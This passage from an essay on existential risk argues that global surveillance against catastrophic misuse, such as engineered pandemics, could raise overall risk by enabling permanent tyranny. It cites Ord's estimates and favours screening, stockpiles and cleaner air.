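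Abuse is the more serious danger. A world government that could watch everyone might be impossible to remove, and permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. Suppose that surveillance would prevent all catastrophic misuse, and that the existential risk from misuse is 1 in 6,700 per century, as in the invented example used earlier for attacks. Surveillance would still increase existential risk overall if its chance of producing permanent tyranny were greater than 1 in 6,700 per century. It is hard to believe that anyone could make such a system that safe.

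Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics would make a much higher chance of tyranny acceptable, although his figure includes state weapons and accidents that such policing might not prevent. Even someone who accepted his estimate would have good reason to try screening, stockpiles and cleaner air first, since those could reduce the risk without creating a power nobody could remove.
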